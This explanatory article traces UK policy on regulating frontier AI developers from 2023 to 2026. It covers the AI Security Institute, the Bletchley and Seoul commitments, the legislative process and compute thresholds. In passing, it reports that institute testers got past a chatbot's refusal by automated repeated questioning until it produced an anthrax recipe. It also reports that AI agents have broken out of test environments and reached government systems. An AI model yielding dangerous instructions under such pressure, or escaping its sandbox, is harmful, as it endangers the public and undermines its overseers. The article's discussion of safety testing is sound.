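# UK regulation of the most capable AI models: from voluntary commitments to proposed binding rules

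## What the debate is about and how the UK makes such rules

Since 2023 British politicians have debated whether the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models should face legal duties in the United Kingdom, and which ones. The duties under debate include letting outsiders test a model before its release, reporting dangerous incidents, and obeying an order to stop. No British law imposes any of these on the companies as builders of models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the absence of all three among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

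Labour, the governing party, pledged in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By September 2026 ministers had still not announced a bill, although a government spokesperson conceded that existing law might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, supports binding British requirements for the few organisations leading the field.

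### Models, developers and operators

Most software does one job, such as looking for tumours in scans. A general-purpose AI model can do that and also draft a contract, because its maker has trained it on an enormous range of text, computer code and images instead of on examples of a single task. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called "frontier AI" and, in British documents, also "highly capable general-purpose AI".

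This breadth makes the models hard to judge in advance. A House of Commons committee heard that spending more on a model tends to make it more capable, but that not even its creators can say before they build it what it will be able to do in a particular field. Nobody can list the uses of a frontier model the way a regulator can list those of a lift.

Two kinds of organisation matter to the law here: developers, which train the models, and operators, such as hospital trusts, banks or energy companies, which run AI systems in their own services. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT, while thousands of other businesses build services on the same models.

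British law mostly regulates how AI is used, so it applies mostly to operators. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to Parliament, technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the rules that already apply. Product safety and employment law also apply.

A hospital trust might use an assistant, built on an American developer's general-purpose model, that reads referral letters and suggests how urgent each case is. If the assistant's maker intends it for a medical purpose, it counts as a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can order it off the market. Data protection law makes the trust responsible for how it handles patients' records. The model's developer had no specific medical purpose, so device law gives the MHRA little power over it. Even within healthcare, the position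 is unsettled. In *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure*, the Lords Science and Technology Committee asked the government to give the MHRA more powers over AI and to clarify the rules for general-purpose language models.

Use-based law does place some duties on developers. A developer that trains on personal data has duties over that data, and one that runs its own public chatbot may have duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 for the content people encounter there. But these duties concern privacy and online content, and they give no regulator the power to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon and to forbid its release if it could. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the law applies primarily at the point of deployment and leaves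 responsibility with the users of AI instead of its designers.

A regulator that understands hospitals is probably a better judge of a medical AI assistant than a general AI regulator would be. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that regulating by sector was the right approach. It is harder to decide how to handle risks that belong to no sector, or that arise before there is any operator to regulate.

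### The hazards

Cyber-attack is the most immediate of these. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* in May 2026 that AI systems are rapidly getting better at complex attacks, which helps defenders as well as attackers. The worry with biological weapons is that a capable model could guide someone who lacks the expertise. The Cabinet Office, in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, describes the risk that AI could "lower barriers to harmful activity".

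Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Much of the concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. In November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* called that prospect a tipping point. The government's own scientists were more guarded. They wrote in a letter, which the Prime Minister read to MPs, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that they remained highly uncertain (quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).

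The hazards raise different legal problems. The criminal law can already punish an attacker who misuses a released model, if the police can find them. Loss of control may happen without an attacker or a customer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents, systems which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would not cover an accident during testing.

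### Where the developers are

Most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach" in the committee's phrase. The main British link is Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but belongs to an American group. Opening a 2026 hearing of what was then the Business and Trade Committee, the chair called the United States and China the two dominant players and said Britain had fewer resources but real strengths in research, AI safety and applied AI.

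The committee's phrase is a little too strong. British data protection law and the Online Safety Act both apply to foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Parliament could similarly impose duties on companies that supply AI models in Britain. But it could not easily inspect a training run in California or recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and copy. Chinese developers are releasing more and more of their models this way.

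### The AI Security Institute

Britain has a public research institute for AI rather than a regulator for developers. In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body of its kind, as Thian recounts in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The announcement, which the defence and aerospace trade body ADS published as *UK AI Security Institute established*, linked the new name to a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

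A New York Times report of May 2026, which The Indian Express published as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes one of the institute's tests. Four of its experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and the chatbot refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The testers pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. According to the report, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

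AISI cannot compel anyone to take part. A minister told MPs in May 2026, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI can report its findings to the company and to ministers, but it cannot order a model off the market, as the MHRA can with a dangerous device.

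AISI also lacks a statutory footing, as no Act of Parliament sets out its existence, duties or powers. Ministers created it by administrative decision, and can rename it, move it or close it in the same way. On 22 July 2026 the incoming Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet shows overall AI strategy moving there too. Narayan (2026), now minister for AI, wrote from the Cabinet Office to the committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" open.

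The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as teams for policy, operations and strategy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The £66 million figure predates the Budget of October 2026, for which HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts the funding of AISI's American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much.

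### How a rule becomes law

To turn voluntary cooperation into a duty, ministers need legislation, and the process has several stages at which a proposal can stall.

Governments often begin with a White Paper, which sets out policy but has no legal force, as the UK government did for AI in March 2023. At a hearing in the UK Parliament later that year, the chair of a Lords committee suggested to the AI minister that the government had since shifted its focus from opportunity towards safety and risk.

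The King's Speech is a firmer signal. It opens each session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. The King reads the speech, but ministers write it and list the main bills they plan to introduce. The list isn't binding, so ministers can drop a listed bill or introduce others.

A bill is a draft Act. It has to pass through the House of Commons, whose members voters elect, and the House of Lords, whose members are mostly appointees. Each House takes it through the same steps:

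- First reading is a formality that puts the bill on the record.
- Second reading is a debate on the principle, and a House can reject the bill there.
- At committee stage members go through the text clause by clause and propose amendments.
- At report stage the whole House considers the amended text and can change it again.
- Third reading is the last debate before the bill goes to the other House.

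The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree on one text, though the Commons can override the Lords on most bills if it accepts a delay of about a year. Royal Assent, the King's formal approval, turns the bill into an Act. Some duties take effect that day, and others only when ministers bring them into force.

A bill that hasn't passed by the end of a session normally lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of networks and information systems, was carried over in 2026, and clauses proposed for it that October would create powers over AI agents. Adding clauses to a bill already in Parliament is generally quicker than starting a new one, but the clauses have to fit the bill's subject.

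Backbench MPs and peers can introduce their own bills, called private members' bills. These get little parliamentary time and seldom pass without the government's support, so their sponsors often use them to publicise a cause. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is the latest of several that seek to curb or control AI development, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes.

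Ministers set much of the detail of British regulation in secondary legislation, using powers that Parliament has given them in an Act to make rules on a defined subject. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the rules before they can take lasting effect. The negative procedure gives Parliament less control, because the rules stand unless one House votes them down. Members can almost never amend the text under either procedure.

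Business Quarter notes that a threshold fitted to today's frontier AI systems can quickly go out of date, while a loose definition may catch firms that pose much smaller risks. Secondary legislation lets ministers revise a threshold without a new Act, but it also means Parliament may vote on the Act without knowing which companies the duties will cover.

Select committees are outside this process but put pressure on it. These groups of MPs, peers or both take evidence and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply but can reject the recommendations. In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that it had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, and then put their evidence to representatives of four leading AI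 companies.

### Timeline

- **March 2023:** The Conservative government publishes its AI White Paper.
- **November 2023:** The government founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024:** The Commons science committee backs regulation by sector and addresses its advice to whoever wins the coming election.
- **June 2024:** Labour's manifesto promises binding regulation of the most powerful models' developers; the party wins office in July.
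- **February 2025:** Ministers rename the institute the AI Security Institute.
- **22 July 2026:** Andy Burnham's new government moves AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **14 September 2026:** The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill and a single AI regulator.
- **October 2026:** Ministers propose powers over AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- **18 November 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes its call for an AI Safety and Security Bill.
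- **30 November 2026:** Burnham tells MPs that humans must keep control of AI, and 10 Downing Street sets out his plan for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

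## 2023 to May 2024: voluntary commitments and the first official case for binding rules

In March 2023 the Conservative government thought it was too early to make binding rules for the companies that train general-purpose models. Over the next ten months it asked those companies for voluntary commitments, and then published a case for binding rules without promising a bill. AISI's access to unreleased models still depends on voluntary commitments of this kind.

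### The White Paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, proposed regulating the uses of AI instead of the technology itself. For example, a chatbot that sorts enquiries for an online clothes shop would not need the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Ministers also chose not to label whole sectors as dangerous, because even in critical infrastructure, a system that only looks for scratches on machinery may carry little risk.

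They also described AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving it a strict legal definition. An adaptive system works from patterns it has found in data and may do things its programmers did not foresee. An autonomous system can make some decisions without a person's express intention or continuing control. Together, these features make it hard to explain what a system has done and to decide who is responsible.

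Ministers asked the existing regulators to apply five principles, each within its own field:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the organisations responsible should keep assessing the risks for as long as a system is in use.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
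- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** Somebody identifiable should be responsible at each stage of supplying and using a system.
- **Contestability and redress:** People should be able to challenge a decision or outcome that harms them.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Regulators could act on them only through powers Parliament had already granted, and the UK government acknowledged that its approach created no new rights or routes to redress. A job applicant rejected by an AI recruitment tool could cite the principle of contestability, but would still have to bring a claim under equality or data protection law.

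Some regulators told ministers that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. Ministers therefore expected to legislate later to require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator could have met that duty by considering a principle and concluding that its sector needed no action, and developers would have had no new duty. Ministers said they would drop the idea if the principles worked without it, and the Conservatives left office without introducing it. Ministers also ruled out a single AI regulator, which they thought would confuse businesses and get in the way of the expert regulators, and gave coordination to a team inside government.

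Ministers chose not to legislate mainly because they thought rigid rules might hold back innovation and go out of date as the technology changed. Compliance would be hardest for small firms, and the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushed attempts to regulate AI would stifle innovation. Ministers agreed that they needed more evidence before legislating. They also saw a commercial advantage, because Britain had left the European Union and could offer AI companies its own regulatory regime.

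Concern for small firms is a weak reason for not regulating frontier developers, since hardly any small firm trains such a model. The lack of evidence was a better reason, because the government then had very few people who understood the models. Ministers also thought they could wait because a sovereign Parliament can reliably pass targeted measures when a problem appears. Parliament can do so, but no government has yet introduced such a bill.

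### What the White Paper left for later

The White Paper briefly discusses "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots. Here the UK government came close to arguing against its own plan. It accepted that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. It also noted that only a few organisations developed foundation models, and that researchers had not agreed on how the models work or how much they can do.

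Even so, ministers called specific regulation of foundation models "premature". They thought it would risk stifling innovation and might discourage other businesses from adopting AI. They also declined to change the law on liability. Making a hospital or a bank liable for faults in a model it did not train could deter it from using AI, while making the developer liable for every use others found for its model could discourage development. These worries about liability are reasonable, but they have less bearing on whether developers should have to report what they are building. Ministers were more open to that in the White Paper, where they mentioned a statutory reporting requirement for models above a certain size as one possibility.

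The most serious risks get only a brief mention. Ministers expected the central team to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, and gave as examples existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the biosecurity risks of AI. AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people across most economically valuable work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches the social effects of data and AI, published its assessment, *Regulating AI in the UK*, in July 2023. It pointed out that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator or only partial regulation, so nobody was clearly responsible for applying the five principles there. It also doubted that regulators had the powers and money to do what ministers asked of them. It recommended mandatory reporting for developers, which would have given the government a legal right to information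 it could otherwise only request.

In an interim report at the end of August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers to put a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech. It warned that, with an election coming, a new law might otherwise not arrive until 2025, by which time the European Union and the United States could have set the standards that others would follow.

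Ministers did not take the advice. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, said in a speech in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The King's Speech of 7 November included a bill on self-driving vehicles but none on AI in general. Sunak's objection only partly answered the committee, because a narrow bill could have given the government powers to obtain the information he said he lacked.

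### Promises of access and published safety policies

By then the government considered the risks more urgent, though its position on legislation had not changed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, two weeks before the White Paper, and that spring prominent AI researchers and company heads warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival.

The Foundation Model Taskforce shifted during 2023 from building British capability towards safety research. In March ministers presented it as a way to build that capability in foundation models and secure the benefits. They gave it an initial £100 million in April, and in June appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of advanced AI, to chair it. By September it was the Frontier AI Taskforce, with safety research as its main work, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government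 reported in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the White Paper consultation, that about 20 people in government had been working on AI issues in February 2023. By the end of the year there were more than 160, in the new institute and a new policy directorate.

On 12 June 2023 Sunak told an audience at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. "Priority" access did not have to come before a model's release, and nobody said publicly how long testers would have. The announcement also did not specify whether they could examine a model with its safeguards switched off. This matters because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses to answer dangerous questions.

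In July seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government built on these in the autumn, when Donelan wrote to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies before the summit Britain would host in November. All seven did so.

To help readers judge the policies, ministers published a guide on 27 October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine kinds of safety practice. Six of them correspond to what many leading companies had promised in July:

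- testing models for dangerous abilities, including by having people try to make them misbehave;
- sharing information about models and incidents with governments and others;
- protecting models from theft;
- giving outsiders a way to report faults;
- marking AI-generated material;
- doing research on the risks.

Officials added two more: preventing misuse after release and checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities. They also emphasised a practice they called "responsible capability scaling", which became the model for the later commitments at Seoul.

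Under responsible capability scaling, a developer decides in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. It assesses the risks before development as well as before release, because even an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or the developer uses it carelessly internally. It then sets risk thresholds, such as a level of added risk of cyber-attack that would make release unacceptable. For each threshold, it names the protections it will put in place, and once they are in place it assesses the remaining risk. If a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready, the developer should be prepared to pause development or release.

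The later commitments kept only some of this detail. Officials suggested that companies tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. They admitted that testing was too immature for this to work for every risk, and advised companies to set lower warning thresholds so that they would not overshoot the real ones. They also suggested that developers tell the relevant government when a model met a threshold, and again before releasing it, once they had put the protections in place and reassessed the risk.

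None of this was compulsory. The UK government described the guide as a potential menu, said it was not suggesting any particular combination of practices, and left each company to judge which practices applied to it. Publication had some value because outsiders could compare the companies' policies with each other and with the guide, but a company whose policy compared badly faced embarrassment at most.

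### Two agreements at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced two agreements that people often confuse.

One was the Bletchley Declaration, agreed on the first day by the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not, and that the companies developing them had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. No company was a party to the declaration, and it did not require states to legislate or give anyone the right to test a model.

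The arrangement on testing came the next day, from a session between leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China. The session's conclusions are in a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what participants agreed, not a signed contract. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a later agreement between ten countries and the European Union, cites it as the "Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". Governments and companies accepted that both had a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. According to the UK government, leading companies also pledged to give the new AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems.

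The testing arrangement mattered more to the British debate because it dealt with particular companies and unreleased models. It was also the looser of the two on practical points, with no timetable for handing over a model, no minimum testing period, and no agreement on what would happen if a company refused.

Ministers did not intend the institute to declare any system safe, because it was not clear that available testing techniques could justify such a verdict. The government hoped that progress in testing would at least provide early warning of the most worrying risks. The limits of testing complicate a common proposal for binding rules, that a model must pass a test before release. If nobody can certify that a model is safe, the law can require the test and perhaps block a model that fails badly, but a pass will be only weak evidence of safety.

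### The February 2024 response

On 6 February 2024 ministers published their response to the White Paper consultation. They kept their earlier approach for most AI systems, arguing that the level of risk depends on where and how people use them. But they made an exception for highly capable general-purpose models and, unlike in 2023, argued that these might need binding rules.

The UK government's case for binding rules began with the wide range of uses for the most capable models. If many businesses build on one model, a single flaw can cause harm in several sectors at once. Biased output, for example, could affect both patients and job applicants, and each regulator would see only the harm within its own field. Some regulators could already enforce existing law against developers, but many struggled to, and it was not always clear how the existing rules applied. Most of those rules bind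 operators, which may be badly placed to find a fault in a model they did not train. Ministers concluded that the developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities, and that their systems were the least covered by existing regulation while posing some of the greatest potential risks.

They illustrated this with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. A British company built the tool on a foundation model that an overseas developer had trained on biased employment data. A well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, is rejected and claims discrimination. The accountancy firm will usually be liable, and the British company will be in limited circumstances, but Ms Smith will find it hard to hold the overseas developer liable, even though its model caused the problem.

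The example illustrates the liability problem well but supports the rest of the government's argument rather poorly. Courts can compensate Ms Smith, and a change in equality law could let her claim against the developer. Compensation is much less adequate when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. For risks of that size, the stronger argument is that only the developer can act before release, but the government made that argument only in general terms.

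Ministers then considered how long voluntary measures would be enough. The measures had been quick to arrange and had let officials learn what worked. But companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and ministers wrote that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary promises would also become much harder to manage if more companies reached the frontier. Some countries had started to go further, and the response mentioned mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems in the United States. Ministers expected every country to eventually want binding measures for the most capable models.

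Ministers considered placing duties on the small number of companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. They proposed to identify these models by training compute and tests of capability. Developers might have to be open about matters such as their training data, meet requirements on risk management and corporate governance, or act against misuse and unfair bias before or after training. Ministers saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing before release, including for models that a developer meant to make freely available. They added that open release had, on the whole, been good for innovation and accountability.

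The government's response left several of the hardest matters as questions for further work. Ministers asked at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development, whether some capabilities should trigger controls on open release, and whether to change civil or criminal liability. They had not chosen a regulator or a penalty, and they promised only to keep assessing whether a British law would need to apply to companies abroad. The response was therefore some way from a draft bill, though the government's accompanying press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, promoted a case for "targeted binding requirements".

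#### The conditions for legislating

The government also explained what would have to be true before it introduced such requirements. The conditions are spread over a single paragraph of the response, and amount to the following:

1. Existing safeguards are no longer adequate.
2. Ministers have identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. Ministers are not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively.
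4. Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks effectively.
5. Ministers are confident that mandatory measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Together, these conditions are hard to meet. The one about voluntary measures is probably the easiest, since it refers to all relevant companies and one unreliable company could be enough to meet it. The last is much harder, because ministers would need to be confident about the effects of a kind of regulation that hardly any country had tried, and opponents could always say that there was not yet enough evidence.

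The government also depended largely on what companies chose to show it to learn whether safeguards had become inadequate or a company was breaking its promises. A company that withheld a model from testers would give ministers a reason to legislate, but it would also deny them the test results that might have shown how urgent legislation was. A reporting duty would have helped, but under the government's scheme it too had to satisfy the conditions first.

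Ministers also did not say how they would measure any of it, or by when. They thought that every country would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *What is in store for UK AI*, found it unclear when that point would come. It noted press reports in January that the government would publish tests to help it decide. Businesses would have welcomed something more objective than the five conditions, which leave ministers free to reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Another law firm, Cooley, in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, expected an update on the new responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the government that was to write it lost office in July.

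In the meantime, ministers relied on the sectoral regulators. They asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and gave them a total of £10 million to develop skills and tools. They kept the principles non-statutory but said they would review this in light of the plans.

#### The Lords committee's disagreement about priorities

Four days before the response appeared, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report, *Large language models and generative AI*. Like ministers, the committee thought extensive legislation on large language models would be a mistake while the technology was so new. It worried more than they did about missed opportunities, and thought the debate had focused too much on remote catastrophic risks and too little on nearer ones, such as cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse material. It also warned that the largest companies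 might shape the rules to suit themselves.

The committee nevertheless went further than the government on testing, and recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Peers who thought talk of extinction was exaggerated still did not want to leave companies to decide whether to test. This is some evidence that the case for compulsory testing does not depend on accepting the most alarming forecasts. Ministers did not adopt the recommendation. They kept to the position in the February response, that they would introduce mandatory measures when they were confident it was the right time.

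### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next summit, and on 21 May 2024 they announced promises from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) officially records the promises, and officials later added more signatories to it. The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and others on the list are from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

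At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would deal with severe risks, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Some companies already had such policies. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are insufficient.

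The commitments fall under three headings: managing risk, accountability within the company, and openness to outsiders. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text. The main provisions, and the decisions left to the companies, are as follows.

| Subject | What each company promised | What it could decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | To assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Which tests to run, and how far to use outside testers |
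| Thresholds | To set out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to check whether a model had reached it | Where that point lies, after taking outside advice as appropriate |
| Mitigations | To explain how it would keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased parameters from theft | Which protections are good enough |
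| Models above a threshold | To go ahead only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model at all | Whether the remaining risk is in fact below the threshold |
| Accountability | To assign responsibility and resources for all this inside the company, and keep the arrangements under review | How to organise itself |
| Transparency | To report publicly on how it was carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders had in its risk assessments | What to withhold because publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |

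The promise not to develop or deploy a model is the strongest commitment these companies had made as a group. It covers development as well as release, so it could apply to an accident during testing. But it takes effect only if a company has set a threshold, concluded that its model exceeds it, and decided that no available protection would bring the risk down. A company that was optimistic or set its thresholds high could keep its promise and still release a model that others thought dangerous.

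As a check on this, the text requires a company to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable, so critics can object early. They can tell later that a company has broken its word only if its framework is precise enough, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found the commitments vague.

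The Seoul commitments have a firmer status than the October 2023 guide but contain less. Companies were free to choose which of the guide's practices to follow, whereas they promised to follow the Seoul commitments. However, the guide had suggested that developers notify government when a model met a threshold and again before release. Under the commitments, companies need only share with trusted bodies, as appropriate, the details that they cannot publish. A company could therefore find that its new model had crossed a threshold, decide that its safeguards were sufficient, and go ahead without telling any government first.

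The commitments had a further weakness for Britain. They name the companies' "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered, as a source of advice on thresholds and a recipient of confidential information. None of the sixteen companies was headquartered in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google. The British government had done more than any other to bring the commitments about, but under their terms it could see a company's confidential details only if the company counted it among the trusted bodies.

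Separately, ministers from 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with making biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed only to work on these thresholds, which could in time have replaced the ones that companies set for themselves.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, when asked when it would seek mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The question was pointed because Politico had reported in April that three of four major developers had not yet provided the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley.

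On 22 May, as the summit ended, Sunak called a general election for 4 July. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee rushed out its final report on AI governance before Parliament dissolved. The committee no longer asked for an immediate bill, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments proved insufficient to protect the public. It thought £10 million was clearly too little for the regulators, and it asked the next government to name any developer that had refused the AI Safety Institute access to its models and to report the company's reasons. Publishing this information needed no legislation and would have produced evidence on one of the February conditions. The Conservative ministers who had set those conditions had no time to reply, so their successors had to respond to the report.

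## Which models and developers would be covered

Defining "the most powerful models" in law is much harder than promising to regulate them. A company that could face a fine needs to know whether a rule applies to it, preferably before it pays for a large training run, and a court needs criteria it can check. A bill needs a coverage threshold, a test that decides which models or developers a duty applies to. If ministers set the threshold too high, the law will not cover some dangerous models, but if they set it too low, universities and small firms will need lawyers for models that pose little risk.

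### The definitions of February 2024

In its response to the White Paper consultation, the UK government separated general-purpose models from AI agents and from highly capable narrow AI, which is just as advanced but works within one field, such as biology. The government aimed the proposed duties at developers of general-purpose models because narrow systems were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit. It accepted that it might have to add narrow systems later. Until it did, the duties would not cover a model that only designed proteins, even if that model was more useful than any chatbot for developing poisons.

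Ministers defined highly capable general-purpose models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". This test is relative, so the threshold rises as the industry improves. Suppose the leading model in January can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and five rivals overtake it by December. On a literal reading, the January model no longer qualifies, although it is as dangerous as before. An absolute test, such as a fixed score or a fixed amount of computing, would still cover that model, but would also cover more and more companies as the industry improved.

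Which fault is worse depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to address abilities that nobody has seen before, including those that might lead to loss of control, it makes sense for the test to track the most advanced models. That approach is less suited to preventing misuse, because an attacker needs only a model that is capable enough, and last year's may be. Ministers wanted to address both hazards but did not say which should determine the test.

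Ministers proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly, using training compute and capability benchmarks to forecast what a model would be able to do. They thought the two measures together predicted capability reasonably well "at least for the time being", but that they might need a range of thresholds. They gave no figures. They also asked what a "compound threshold" would look like. If a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a benchmark score, a developer could avoid the rules by staying below either one. Requiring a model to exceed only one would cover more models, including some harmless ones.

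### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced more capable models, so lawmakers use it as a rough sign of what a model might do.

A compute threshold also has practical advantages. Developers have to reserve chips well ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. The total does not depend on whether the company later releases the model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. According to the online copy of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is predictable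 and fairly simple, but it is harder to verify because developers of closed models seldom publish their totals.

Outsiders who know a model's size and the amount of data can estimate the total with a standard approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments a developer trains it on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those "active" parameters.

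Suppose a developer trains a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The model would therefore face the EU's extra duties but none of California's.

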